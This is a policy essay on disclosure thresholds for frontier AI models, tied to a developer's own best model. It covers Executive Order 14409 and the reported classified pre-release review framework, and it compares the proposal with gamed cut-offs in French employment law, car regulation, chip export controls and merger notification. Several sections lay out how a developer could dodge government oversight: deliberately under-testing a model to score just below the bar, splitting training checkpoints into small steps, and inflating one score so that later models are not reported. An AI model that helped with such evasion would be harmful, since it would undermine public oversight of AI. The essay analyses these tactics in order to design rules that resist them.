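# Disclosure thresholds tied to an AI developer's own best model, and how to keep them from being gamed

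## The proposal and the gap it is meant to close

A disclosure threshold is a rule that determines when an AI developer must tell a government about a model. It can depend on the company's size, the computing power used to build the model, or the company's plans for release. In 2026, the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* proposed a different test for the United States, under which a company should disclose any model that performs at least as well as its existing best, at any stage of development and whether or not customers will ever see it. The institute is an advocacy group founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, and its paper is meant to persuade the current one. As of December 2026, no known law contains the test.

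A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day, though the label has no fixed boundary. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. For example, a cyber benchmark might consist of 100 programs with known security flaws, and a model that finds the flaw in 62 of them scores 62. Internal use means use by the developer's own staff or systems, with no outside access. An undisclosed model is one that a developer has built but neither released nor reported to the government. The disclosure trigger is the condition that obliges a developer to report a model.

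### What a threshold can measure

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom and published in June 2025, distinguishes four bases for a threshold: the developer, the cost of the model, the model's capability and its impact. A developer threshold uses things like the number of employees or revenue. Officials can check it without looking at any model, but it doesn't measure what a model can do, and a laboratory with a small staff and no products may still train a strong one.

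Cost thresholds usually count computing power, because a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. But computing power is an indirect measure of capability, and a developer that finds a more efficient method gets more capability from the same amount. A capability threshold is based directly on what worries a security agency, but it requires a test that somebody has to design, run and interpret. An impact threshold is based on the number of users or the harm that follows from use. These mostly become visible after release, so an impact threshold is of little help with a model that is never released.

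The institute's test is a relative capability threshold, which compares a new model's score with that of a reference model, the developer's own best. The bar is the score at which the duty to disclose begins. With an ordinary capability threshold, an agency sets the bar and it stays fixed until the agency changes it. The institute's test instead gives each company its own bar, which rises whenever the company builds a better model.

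The two kinds of bar catch different models. Take an invented benchmark, a fixed bar of 70, and two invented developers:

| Developer | Its best score so far | New model's score | Fixed bar of 70 | Bar at the developer's own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 83 | report | report |
| Large | 80 | 75 | report | no report |
| Small | 40 | 42 | no report | report |

The large developer's score of 75 is far above anything the small developer has, but only the fixed threshold requires the company to report it. The relative test requires the small developer to report its 42, a score that would alarm nobody. With the relative test, though, nobody has to decide in advance which score is dangerous or revise the number every few months as models improve. A drafter would probably want a fixed threshold to exclude weak models and a relative one to decide when a strong developer has to report.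 The institute's paper goes some way towards that combination, because it builds on a fixed threshold that the US government had already ordered its agencies to set.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3, which concerns new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build two things, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

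Clause 3(a) calls for a classified benchmarking process, which the agencies must use to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. A commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that this lets one official both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The public text contains no score and does not describe the tests. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the missing definition among the matters Congress might want to consider. Developers and researchers are to see the assessments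 "as appropriate".

Clause 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners" (outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a model early), and work with the government to choose those partners.

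The gap the institute complains of arises because the 30 days are counted back from a planned release. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, its engineers start using it that day, and the company plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 June. The government's access can begin on 2 May at the earliest. For the 62 days before that, staff can use the model and the government may not know it exists. If the company decides in April to keep the model for its own research, there is no planned release, so the 30-day period never starts. The developer's right to ask about a model under development could bring the government in sooner, but only if the developer chooses to ask, and the clause leaves open whether asking involves any testing.

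Earlier arrangements were also tied to a model's release. The Congressional Research Service says that, under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology was to receive access to major new models "prior to and following their public release".

Clause 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute an AI model. Congress can still legislate, and section 5 of the order preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two named Claude models. A duty to report a model is also less restrictive than a licence, since the developer can go ahead without waiting for an answer. But section 3 provides no basis for compulsory reporting, because the only thing it directs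 agencies to design for developers is voluntary.

The Congressional Research Service saw three ways this design could leave models out: major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might draw the criteria for covered models narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The institute complains of a fourth, in which a developer takes part in good faith, has a model that easily meets the criteria, and still has no occasion to show it to anyone.

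### Where implementation stands

The agencies met the deadline. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The article also noted that the order classifies the benchmarking and the threshold but not the framework. On 4 August, officials briefed a handful of companies and told them the administration would not publish the framework, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

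The public therefore knows the contents only through people who were in the room or heard from someone who was. Several of them told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, with no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework excludes open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. If the accounts are right, the framework already relies on a comparison, since a model can only be "state-of-the-art" relative to other models. The leaks do not establish whether those are the whole industry's models or only the company's own, which makes a large difference to how an undisclosed model is treated.

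Two other reported details suggest that the drafters had the product in mind more than the research model behind it, though neither proves that undisclosed models fall outside the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told companies to submit models "as close to launch-ready as possible". That makes sense if the purpose is to test what customers will get, but it pushes the government's first look towards the end of development. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House also agreed to a request from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that developers remain free to run A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of a model) during development without government interference.

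Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to call for a public framework. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury on 1 September, according to its own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The suit seeks to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies.

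The government answered on 30 October and released nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the plaintiff. The details come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the government's letter and its index of withheld records by Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government offers as the record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI laboratories that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government relies on exemptions for national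 security, cyber-security information, confidential business information and internal deliberation. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions as of 6 November.

A list of withheld records includes messages about trusted partners dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for early access five weeks before the date on the framework and continued afterwards. Developers and government are evidently using the part of the process that concerns release. There is no public evidence of similar messages about models that only a developer's staff use.

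Later developments have not addressed this either. In Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, which would make the currently voluntary NSA review of covered models mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give access before initial release, or before deployment after substantial modifications, and the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more. The review would still be tied to release, unless "deployment" turns out to include use by the developer's own staff. The White House also has a voluntary accord with six companies. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI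 accord on Thursday*. An auditor might well come across an undisclosed model, but the milestones the White House announced include no duty to tell the government about it.

### The institute's case for covering undisclosed models

The America First Policy Institute starts from an estimate that, in early 2026, undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. It describes no method, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. It attributes the delay to ordinary engineering after training, when staff spend weeks teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, cutting the cost of running it and improving its performance on important tasks. Its example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. This shows a lag between a finished model and a product, but not secrecy, because o3's existence was public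 throughout those four months.

Two months is also less alarming for a model that is headed for public release. If trusted partners get the model a month before the public, and the government gets it 30 days before the partners, the government has access two months before public release. The problem is models that stay inside the company for longer, or are never released. The institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. It argues that the government therefore cannot see the company's work at all.

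The institute lists four overlapping problems. The government lacks visibility into the most advanced capabilities. A foreign state could steal an undisclosed model and have something better than American defenders have. An employee could misuse one, since staff typically have unrestricted access. And controls on a named model do not apply to its successor; the institute cites reports that a successor to Anthropic's Mythos 5 finished training in late June and faced no export controls. The strength of the evidence for these points varies a good deal. The institute's reading of the executive order matches the text, including its concession that the clause on models "under development" might allow earlier contact. The argument about a successor rests on unconfirmed reports and an apparently leaked letter. The institute offers no case of theft or misuse involving an undisclosed model. It argues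 from the general threat of espionage and the number of foreign nationals on research staffs, which are some evidence of exposure but very little evidence of how likely harm is.

Another part of the argument has better support. Companies now use their newest models to build the next ones, so a model can matter a great deal even if it never goes on sale. The institute cites Anthropic's report that production code per employee in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the pre-2025 average, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. These are the company's own numbers, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but they make it hard to treat internal use as only a stage before release.

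The paper then offers the administration three policy options:

- **Extend the voluntary framework.** The agencies would announce that helping to determine whether a model under development is covered entails access to it, as soon as it equals or surpasses the best model otherwise available within the company. This needs no new legal authority, and a developer that dislikes it can stay out.
- **Require access.** The president would oblige top companies to submit new covered models, or models likely to prove covered if tested, at that same moment. Here the fixed threshold selects the models and the relative one sets the date. The paper does not identify the legal power the president would use, and section 3 of the order cannot be it.
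- **Require or invite regular reports.** Companies would tell the government periodically, perhaps every month, about the capabilities of their best undisclosed models, with benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to running them and known vulnerabilities. Officials would learn what exists without getting their hands on it.

The reports would go to the NSA, the Treasury and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's small testing body. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre had since been renamed and had a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent head and no recent public research. That is little capacity for handling monthly technical reports from several companies.

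The institute wants the same threshold under all three options. A system at any stage of development is subject to disclosure once it scores "at or above" the company's own best on the classified benchmarks. The threshold includes no margin (a number of points by which a new model must beat the old one) and no tolerance (an allowance below the old score for measurement error). The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, but the institute would add others, including some for biological weapons, once those capabilities become sufficiently advanced.

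The wording is meant to block two evasions that the paper names, in which a company slightly alters a top model or argues that it does not intend to release that particular version. For example, a developer's staff might use a model from March, while its customers get a slightly modified version in June. The developer could truthfully say that the March version is not for release, and the government would see only the June version, in the last 30 days before launch. The phrase about the stage of development addresses this by making the test depend only on the model's score, whatever the company intends to release.

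The proposal relies on the words "at or above" to stop developers from evading the threshold by slightly altering a model. A trivially changed copy will often tie with the original, and a rule that covered only models above the company's best would miss it. But the wording doesn't cover a copy that is slightly worse. If the company's best model scores 80, a version that scores 79 falls below the threshold, although the missing point would hardly matter to someone defending a power grid. The claim that developers could not "further" game such a threshold is therefore too strong for the current text.

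Disclosure "immediately upon" reaching the bar is also difficult in practice. The benchmark is secret and the agencies share assessments only as they see fit, so a developer may not know its model's score, and officials cannot test a model they do not know about.

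## How companies respond to rules with a cut-off

A cut-off is a point at which a small change in a measured quantity brings a large change in what the law requires. For many years, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to have a works council (an elected staff committee with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. A firm that would otherwise have had 51 employees therefore had a reason to have 49, or to appear to. Economists look for this behavior by checking whether firms cluster just below the cut-off.

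Under the America First Policy Institute's proposal, a developer whose best model scores 80 would face such a cut-off with every new model. No developer has yet worked under a threshold of this kind, so the evidence must come from employment law, cars, computer chips and mergers. Companies in those fields have sometimes changed what the rule measures, sometimes only the measurement, and sometimes only the legal description of what they were doing. A drafter needs to know which response to expect, because a clause that stops one may not stop the others.

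### French firms with 49 employees

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used French tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the duties at 50 employees cost. In their model, a manager chooses how many workers, n, to employ at a wage w. Output is a·f(n), where a is the manager's ability and each extra worker adds a little less than the one before. The firm's profit is then:

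- a·f(n) − w·n with up to 49 workers
- a·f(n) − τ·w·n − F with 50 or more

Here τ is the factor by which the duties raise the cost of labour, and F is a fixed cost of being above the line. The higher labour cost applies to all the workers, including the first 49, so a firm that would gain only slightly from growing loses by crossing the line. At some level of ability, a manager is indifferent between staying at 49 and jumping to a larger size, m:

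a·f(49) − 49w = a·f(m) − τ·w·m − F

Less able managers keep their firms at 49 employees or fewer. The model predicts a spike at 49, no firms between 50 and m, and fewer firms than usual at every larger size, because even the firms that accept the duties hire fewer people.

The real distribution is less tidy, with the bulge beginning at about 46 employees and some firms in the gap. Garicano and colleagues attribute this to errors in measuring employment. For manufacturing firms in 2000, they estimate that m is about 59 and that the duties cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The tax figure depends on how quickly the returns to extra workers are assumed to diminish, and other plausible assumptions gave figures from 0.7% to 5.9%. Firms just below the threshold were also more likely to stay the same size. Of those with 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 again the next year, while only 4%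 of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52 kept the same number.

All of this relies on the headcount that firms declared. A firm that reports 49 workers on its tax return may have decided not to hire a fiftieth, or it may have hired one and left that person out of the count.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, tested whether firms really stay below the threshold or only report that they do. French employers also send the social security system a record for each employee, which is hard to falsify because pensions and benefits depend on it. When the economists rebuilt firms' headcounts from these records for 2002 to 2015, the spike at 49 disappeared. Many firms of every size got their headcount wrong, but the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% near the 50-employee threshold. The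 proportion understating by exactly one jumped at a true size of 50, the proportion understating by exactly two jumped at 51, and the pattern continued, with traces among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. There were no matching spikes in overstatement just below the threshold, as there should have been if the rebuilt figures were simply noisy.

Firms could report a false number with little risk because it usually didn't affect their tax bill, so officials rarely checked it. The false number was useful to them because it was the only figure that outside unions and most employees could see. The legally correct count, which gave part-time staff less weight, required information that only the employer held. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* size reached 50, but not when the true size did.

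Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, because lying to the authorities carries heavy fines and prison sentences and because social security data gave similar estimates. Askenazy and colleagues reply that those penalties don't deter firms from misreporting a figure that doesn't affect their tax. Askenazy and colleagues have the stronger evidence about the spike. However, the 2.3% estimate depends mainly on the shortfall of firms at all sizes above the threshold rather than on the spike, and they accept that the duties may well be costly.

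Volkswagen's diesel software is a better-known case of changing the measurement. It detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI developer could get a similar result with much less engineering by putting less effort into testing its model.

The French firms also didn't cluster just short of the legal requirement. During most of the period, a firm had to set up a works council only after it had been above the threshold for 12 of the previous 36 months, and Askenazy and colleagues found no build-up of firms at 11 months. Employers manipulated the number that other people looked at, which under a disclosure rule would be the benchmark score.

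### Heavier cars and slower chips

Car makers have responded to a cut-off by changing the product. Japan's fuel-economy standards set a target that falls in steps as a car gets heavier, so adding a few kilograms to a car just below a cut-off gives it an easier target. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) compares the actual distribution of vehicle weights with the smooth one expected without the steps, and estimates that manufacturers made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average.

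Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the rule worked partly against its purpose. They are also more dangerous to people outside them, and a rough calculation in the working paper puts the resulting loss at about $1 billion a year. Ito and Sallee's 2018 article keeps the central finding that cars got heavier in response to the regulation.

The target varied with a car's weight to spread the cost of compliance more evenly, because a strict target is harder for a heavy car to meet. The rule wasn't meant to regulate weight itself, but manufacturers could change it, and they did. Release plans have a similar role in the current US framework for AI models, since a developer can change them without changing the model.

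On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its limits on processing performance and interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips) measured roughly what the government cared about. The restriction applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so a manufacturer could keep the performance and slow down the connections. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to comply.

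A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on interconnect bandwidth and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its area. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the new limit would cover the A800 and H800.

Nvidia had a reason to make a slightly worse product, because it could sell that product in a market that was closed to the better one. A duty to disclose a model doesn't close any market, so a developer that held back capability would only be avoiding a report. Most developers would probably look for an easier way to avoid it.

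### Mergers under another name

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies before they complete an acquisition above a certain size. It is a useful comparison because it also requires disclosure to the government, and because the companies write the documents that determine whether it applies.

In the late 1980s the size threshold was $15 million. Some investors who were quietly buying shares in a company wanted to stay below it, because a filing would have required them to tell the company. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's review of the cases, describes how an investment bank bought further shares in its own name, under an agreement that let the investor take them over later. Neither holding had to be counted with the other, although together they exceeded the threshold. The government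 treated the bank as the investors' agent and obtained settlements in 1988, including $750,000 from Donald Trump.

The legal basis was a general anti-avoidance rule, under which officials disregard arrangements made mainly to escape a legal duty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), usually called rule 801.90, officials ignore any transaction or device used to avoid the Act and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

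The sale of Toshiba Medical Systems to Canon in 2016 shows how far the form can be from the substance. Toshiba needed the money on its books by 31 March, which left no time for a filing. It therefore divided the ownership of the business:

- Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options over almost all the ordinary shares.
- A newly created company paid a nominal sum for the 20 shares that carried votes.
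- In December, after filing and receiving clearance, Canon exercised its options and took control.

On paper, Canon had bought no voting shares in March, but it had paid the full price and stood to gain or lose depending on how the business did. The agencies sued in 2019, and Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies, stressed afterwards that its staff could disregard a device that only delays a filing, as well as one that eliminates it.

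FTC staff ask whether the benefit of a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba had an honest reason to hurry, but that didn't help it, because it got the money early only because the filing was late. A structure chosen to save tax would pass, even if it also made a filing unnecessary.

HSF Kramer argues that the rule still allows two companies to price a deal just below the threshold, even expressly to avoid a filing, because the deal really is that small. By the same reasoning, an anti-avoidance clause for AI models could cover a strong model that its developer had renamed or declared unfit for release, but it would do little about a developer that had really trained a weaker model.

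A 2026 dispute concerns a borderline case. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired many of its key staff. Nvidia made no filing, because the FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset for the purposes of the Act, and hiring people isn't an acquisition either. In March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia whether it had chosen the structure to escape review. HSF Kramer thinks rule 801.90 shouldn't apply, since Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. The firm advises merging companies, so it would be expected to favour a narrow reading, but it is right that the arrangement has none of the features that revealed avoidance in the earlier cases, such as a hidden agent or a price paid before clearance for something handed over afterwards.

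### Targets that rise with past performance

The government set the cut-offs discussed so far at fixed levels. A cut-off tied to the developer's own best model would rise as its models improved, which creates another incentive that economists call the ratchet effect.

Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) analyses an enterprise whose future targets depend partly on its current performance. The enterprise has to weigh the reward for good results now against a harder target later. The classic setting is the Soviet factory, whose target was raised after it met or exceeded the plan, according to Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*.

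A hypothetical factory can make 103 tractors in a normal year and 110 in a good one. It earns a bonus each year it meets its target, which starts at 100 and then equals its best output so far. If the first year is good and the factory makes 110, it earns that year's bonus but misses the target in the next two years, which are normal. If it stops at 103 in the first year instead, it earns the bonus in all three. The planner gets seven fewer tractors and doesn't learn that the factory could have made them.

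Experiments suggest that competition weakens the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) modelled a labour market in which firms respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Participants held back substantially when there was no competition, but hardly at all when there was. Field evidence is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests used in earlier research can give false signs of a ratchet effect.

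Fierce competition between AI developers discourages them from deliberately training weaker models, but does much less to discourage them from testing their models badly. It gives them a strong reason to build capable models and to score well on public benchmarks, which customers and investors read. But the benchmarks in the US framework are classified, so a developer loses no sales by scoring poorly on them. A model that only the company's own staff use can also be extremely valuable without a published score. The competition in the experiment was different because it was between employers and between workers, while a developer can't take its model to a rival government with an easier threshold.

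The incentive also points in a different direction from the one in the factory. A Soviet manager wanted to *reach* the target and so preferred a low one. A developer that wants to avoid disclosure would prefer a high bar, because fewer of its later models will reach it. Suppose its best model scores 80 and it trains three more in a year. In the first case below, it tests all three in the ordinary way. In the second, it tests the first of them with far more computing power and better tools than it uses for the others:

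| New model | Ordinary testing | Duty to disclose | Extra effort on the first model only | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82 | yes | 87 | yes |
| Second | 84 | yes | 84 | no |
| Third | 86 | yes | 86 | no |

The developer discloses one model instead of three, and every score in the table is genuine. A drafter thinking only of the Soviet factory would watch for scores that are too low and might miss this. The developer can also use the simpler trick of testing a model badly enough to get 79, which leaves the bar at 80 so that it can repeat the trick with the next model.

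Economists could see the clustering in France and Japan because they had data on a whole economy or a whole car market. A few large AI developers that each produce a handful of models a year will never provide enough data for clustering to be visible. If a company's new model scores 79 against a threshold of 80, that could be manipulation or just as easily an ordinary result.

### How well the remedies worked

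One remedy is to phase in duties at several thresholds instead of imposing them all at one. The 2023 chip rule did this by requiring exporters to notify BIS before selling China and other restricted destinations certain chips that performed just below the limit. An AI developer might owe the government a short notice for a model that scores 75 points and full access for one that scores 80. A developer that got its model's score down from 80 to 79 would then still have to file a notice, and would have to reach 74 to avoid both duties. The chip rule shows that such a tier can be written into law, but that is little evidence of how many workarounds it caught.

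A completely smooth schedule has no step for manufacturers to aim at. The US fuel-economy target, for example, falls gradually as the area between a car's wheels increases. Ito and Sallee point out that such a schedule still creates an incentive to distort, which depends on the slope. Every manufacturer has a mild reason to build a slightly larger car. An engineering study they cite predicted that larger cars would be a major response to tighter standards.

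Using several measures makes a rule harder to avoid if exceeding any one limit triggers the duty, because a company then has to stay below all of them. When a duty applies only to products that exceed *all* the limits, as in the 2022 chip rule, a company can escape it by staying below whichever limit matters least to it. BIS changed the rule in 2023 so that exceeding any one limit was enough. Rules based on the computing power used to train an AI model also have loopholes, so it would be safer to apply a duty when a model meets either a capability test or a computing-power test than to require both.

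A second measure can also serve as a check on the first. In France, social security records exposed false headcounts in tax returns. Yet Askenazy and colleagues found no sign that labour inspectors had used the records for this, and the inspectors' reports described no checks of firm size. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* called for more direct monitoring of compliance. A law of May 2019 had already softened how the thresholds apply, and its supporters had cited estimates of the regulations' cost that assumed firms obeyed them.

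Anti-avoidance clauses have a longer but sparse record. HSF Kramer describes enforcement of rule 801.90 as sporadic, and the lawsuits it reviews all ended in settlements. Canon and Toshiba paid a combined $5 million in penalties, about 0.08% of their deal's $6.1 billion price, more than three years after that price was paid. Penalties on that scale are unlikely to deter a large AI developer. The clause may be more useful as a warning. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk was proposing to buy the drug company Metsera in a way that resembled the Canon deal, and the FTC wrote to its lawyers that firms cannot escape review by splitting an acquisition into steps. Pfizer bought Metsera instead, but it already had an earlier agreement and clearance, so the letter can't fully explain the outcome. A broad clause is also easy to adapt. FTC staff withdrew 2003 guidance that had treated special dividends as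 always outside the rule, and they didn't need a new law to do so.

Nobody knows how many deals rule 801.90 has deterred, since a company that gives up on a scheme leaves no trace of it. To win their cases, investigators needed evidence of who bore the risk, who paid and when. The equivalent for an AI model would be records of which weights it came from, how the company tested it and who used it.

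The remaining remedy is to revise the rule quickly. BIS took a year to revise its chip rules, and Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 in the meantime. The number in a relative bar doesn't need this kind of revision, but the definitions around it might. If a developer found a gap in the definition of a new model, and the agencies also took a year to close it, the delay would be six times the two-month lead that the institute attributes to undisclosed models.

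## Choosing the model that others are compared with

A relative bar rises without anyone revising it, but a drafter still has to decide which model raises it. If s(m) is the score of a new model m, R is the score of the reference model and d is the margin required above it, every rule of this kind has the same form:

disclose m if s(m) ≥ R + d

The America First Policy Institute sets d at zero and takes R from the company's best model. It describes that model both as the best "otherwise available within the company" and as the company's "state-of-the-art level". Under the first wording, a company that deleted its strongest model would lower its threshold, and if its engineers used a rival's model, the rival's score might set the threshold. A definition could fix both problems, but choosing which of the company's own models should supply R is harder.

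### Four candidates

A drafter could take R from any of these:

- the developer's best released model
- its best model of any kind, released or not
- its most recent model, meaning the one it built just before m
- the best model it has already disclosed to the government

Suppose a developer has released and disclosed a model that scores 60. It then builds four more, which score 64, 68, 72 and 76, and keeps them inside the company. The margin is 5 points. The table gives the bar for each model in brackets.

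| Reference model | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best released | no (65) | yes (65) | yes (65) | yes (65) |
| Best of any kind | no (65) | no (69) | no (73) | no (77) |
| Most recent | no (65) | no (69) | no (73) | no (77) |
| Best disclosed | no (65) | yes (65) | no (73) | yes (73) |
| Best of any kind, no margin | yes (60) | yes (64) | yes (68) | yes (72) |

When each new model is compared with the most recent one, every gain is 4 points, so the developer never has to report anything, although its models have improved by 16 points in total. This could continue indefinitely. Comparing with the best model of any kind gives the same result here, because each new model is the best so far and becomes the comparison for the next.

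Those two rules differ only when a new model scores lower than an earlier one. If the developer followed its model scoring 76 with a small, cheap one scoring 50, the most-recent rule would lower the threshold to 55. A model scoring 58 would then need a report, although the government already knows about a better one. The best-of-any-kind rule would not require that report.

Under both rules, a developer also benefits from counting more models. A model that improves from 60 to 76 in a single training run passes through the scores in between. The developer could test the checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) that score 64, 68 and 72 and count each as a separate model, which would turn one 16-point gain into four 4-point gains.

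This trick fails under the best-disclosed rule because only a disclosure raises the score that later models are compared with. The model that scores 64 needs no report, but it doesn't exempt the one that scores 68. If D is the best disclosed score, the developer must disclose any model that scores at least D + d. As long as the developer obeys the rule and the scores are right, its best model is always less than d points above the best one the government knows about, however many small steps the developer takes.

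The best-released rule puts a similar limit on how far an undisclosed model can get ahead of what outsiders can use, which is the gap the America First Policy Institute complains of. However, it leads to repeated reports. Because the threshold would stay at 65, the developer would have to report a side project scoring 66 even after disclosing the model that scored 76. A company that rarely releases anything would have to report most of what it builds.

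The drafter would also have to define "release". Anthropic's Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in cyber and some other areas. According to the institute, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give both models to specific trusted partners in late June 2026, and four days later it lifted the controls on Fable, the public version. If access for a few partners counts as a release, other models would be compared with Mythos. If only public access counts, they would be compared with Fable, and the threshold on a cyber benchmark would probably be lower.

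The remaining option is the institute's own version, which compares each new model with the company's best model and adds no margin. It covers all four models in the example, but also every checkpoint that sets a new record. If a developer tests a checkpoint every week during a 20-week training run and 15 of them set records, it would have to file 15 disclosures for what most people would call one model. Officials could ignore most of these disclosures, but they would have to work out which ones.

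The best disclosed model with a margin is the most practical of the four references. It leaves the models that scored 64 and 72 unreported, but each is less than 5 points better than a model the government already knows about.

### A similar rule in the EU's code of practice

The European Union already has a similar provision in the safety and security chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign it can skip some duties, such as hiring independent evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

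The developer can use an earlier model as the reference only if that model was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or if the developer has completed a full risk assessment of it, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The new model's scores on the relevant benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also have no reason to expect materially greater risk from other differences, such as weaker safeguards.

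An exempt model hasn't been through the full assessment, so it can't become the reference for the next model. The code allows a developer to disregard minor increases in capability that add no material risk. But each increase is still measured from the original reference model, so a developer can't get from 60 to 76 in exempt steps of 4.

If a reference model loses its status, the code gives the developer six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. A disclosure rule would need a similar provision for wrong scores. If officials found that the disclosed score of 68 in the example should have been 63, the threshold would drop from 73 to 68, and the model that scored 72 would then need a report.

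### How large the margin should be

Under the best-disclosed rule, the margin determines how much improvement a developer can leave undisclosed. In the example, a margin of 4 or less requires the developer to report all four models. With a margin of 10, only the model scoring 72 triggers a report, and before that the developer has a model 8 points better than any it has disclosed. With a margin of 20, the developer reports nothing. Officials should therefore start with the largest undisclosed improvement they could accept. But if the margin is smaller than the measurement error, chance will determine whether some models are reported.

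A fixed margin also requires solving a larger share of the remaining tasks at higher scores. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model that improves from 60 to 65 has solved an eighth of the tasks its predecessor failed, while one that improves from 90 to 95 has solved half of them. Once the best disclosed model scores 96, a margin of 5 points sets the threshold at 101, which no model can reach. A template for company safety policies by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists a score of 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A margin of 10 points above that score would already be impossible to reach.

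One solution is to set the margin as a share of the remaining tasks. With a share of one eighth, the bar is:

R + (100 − R)/8

This sets the threshold at 65 when the reference score is 60, 93 when it is 92, and 96.5 when it is 96. Near the top of the scale, though, the threshold depends on one or two tasks, which may contain mistakes. Officials would eventually have to replace the benchmark and retest the reference model on the new one. They can retest it only if somebody has kept a working copy.

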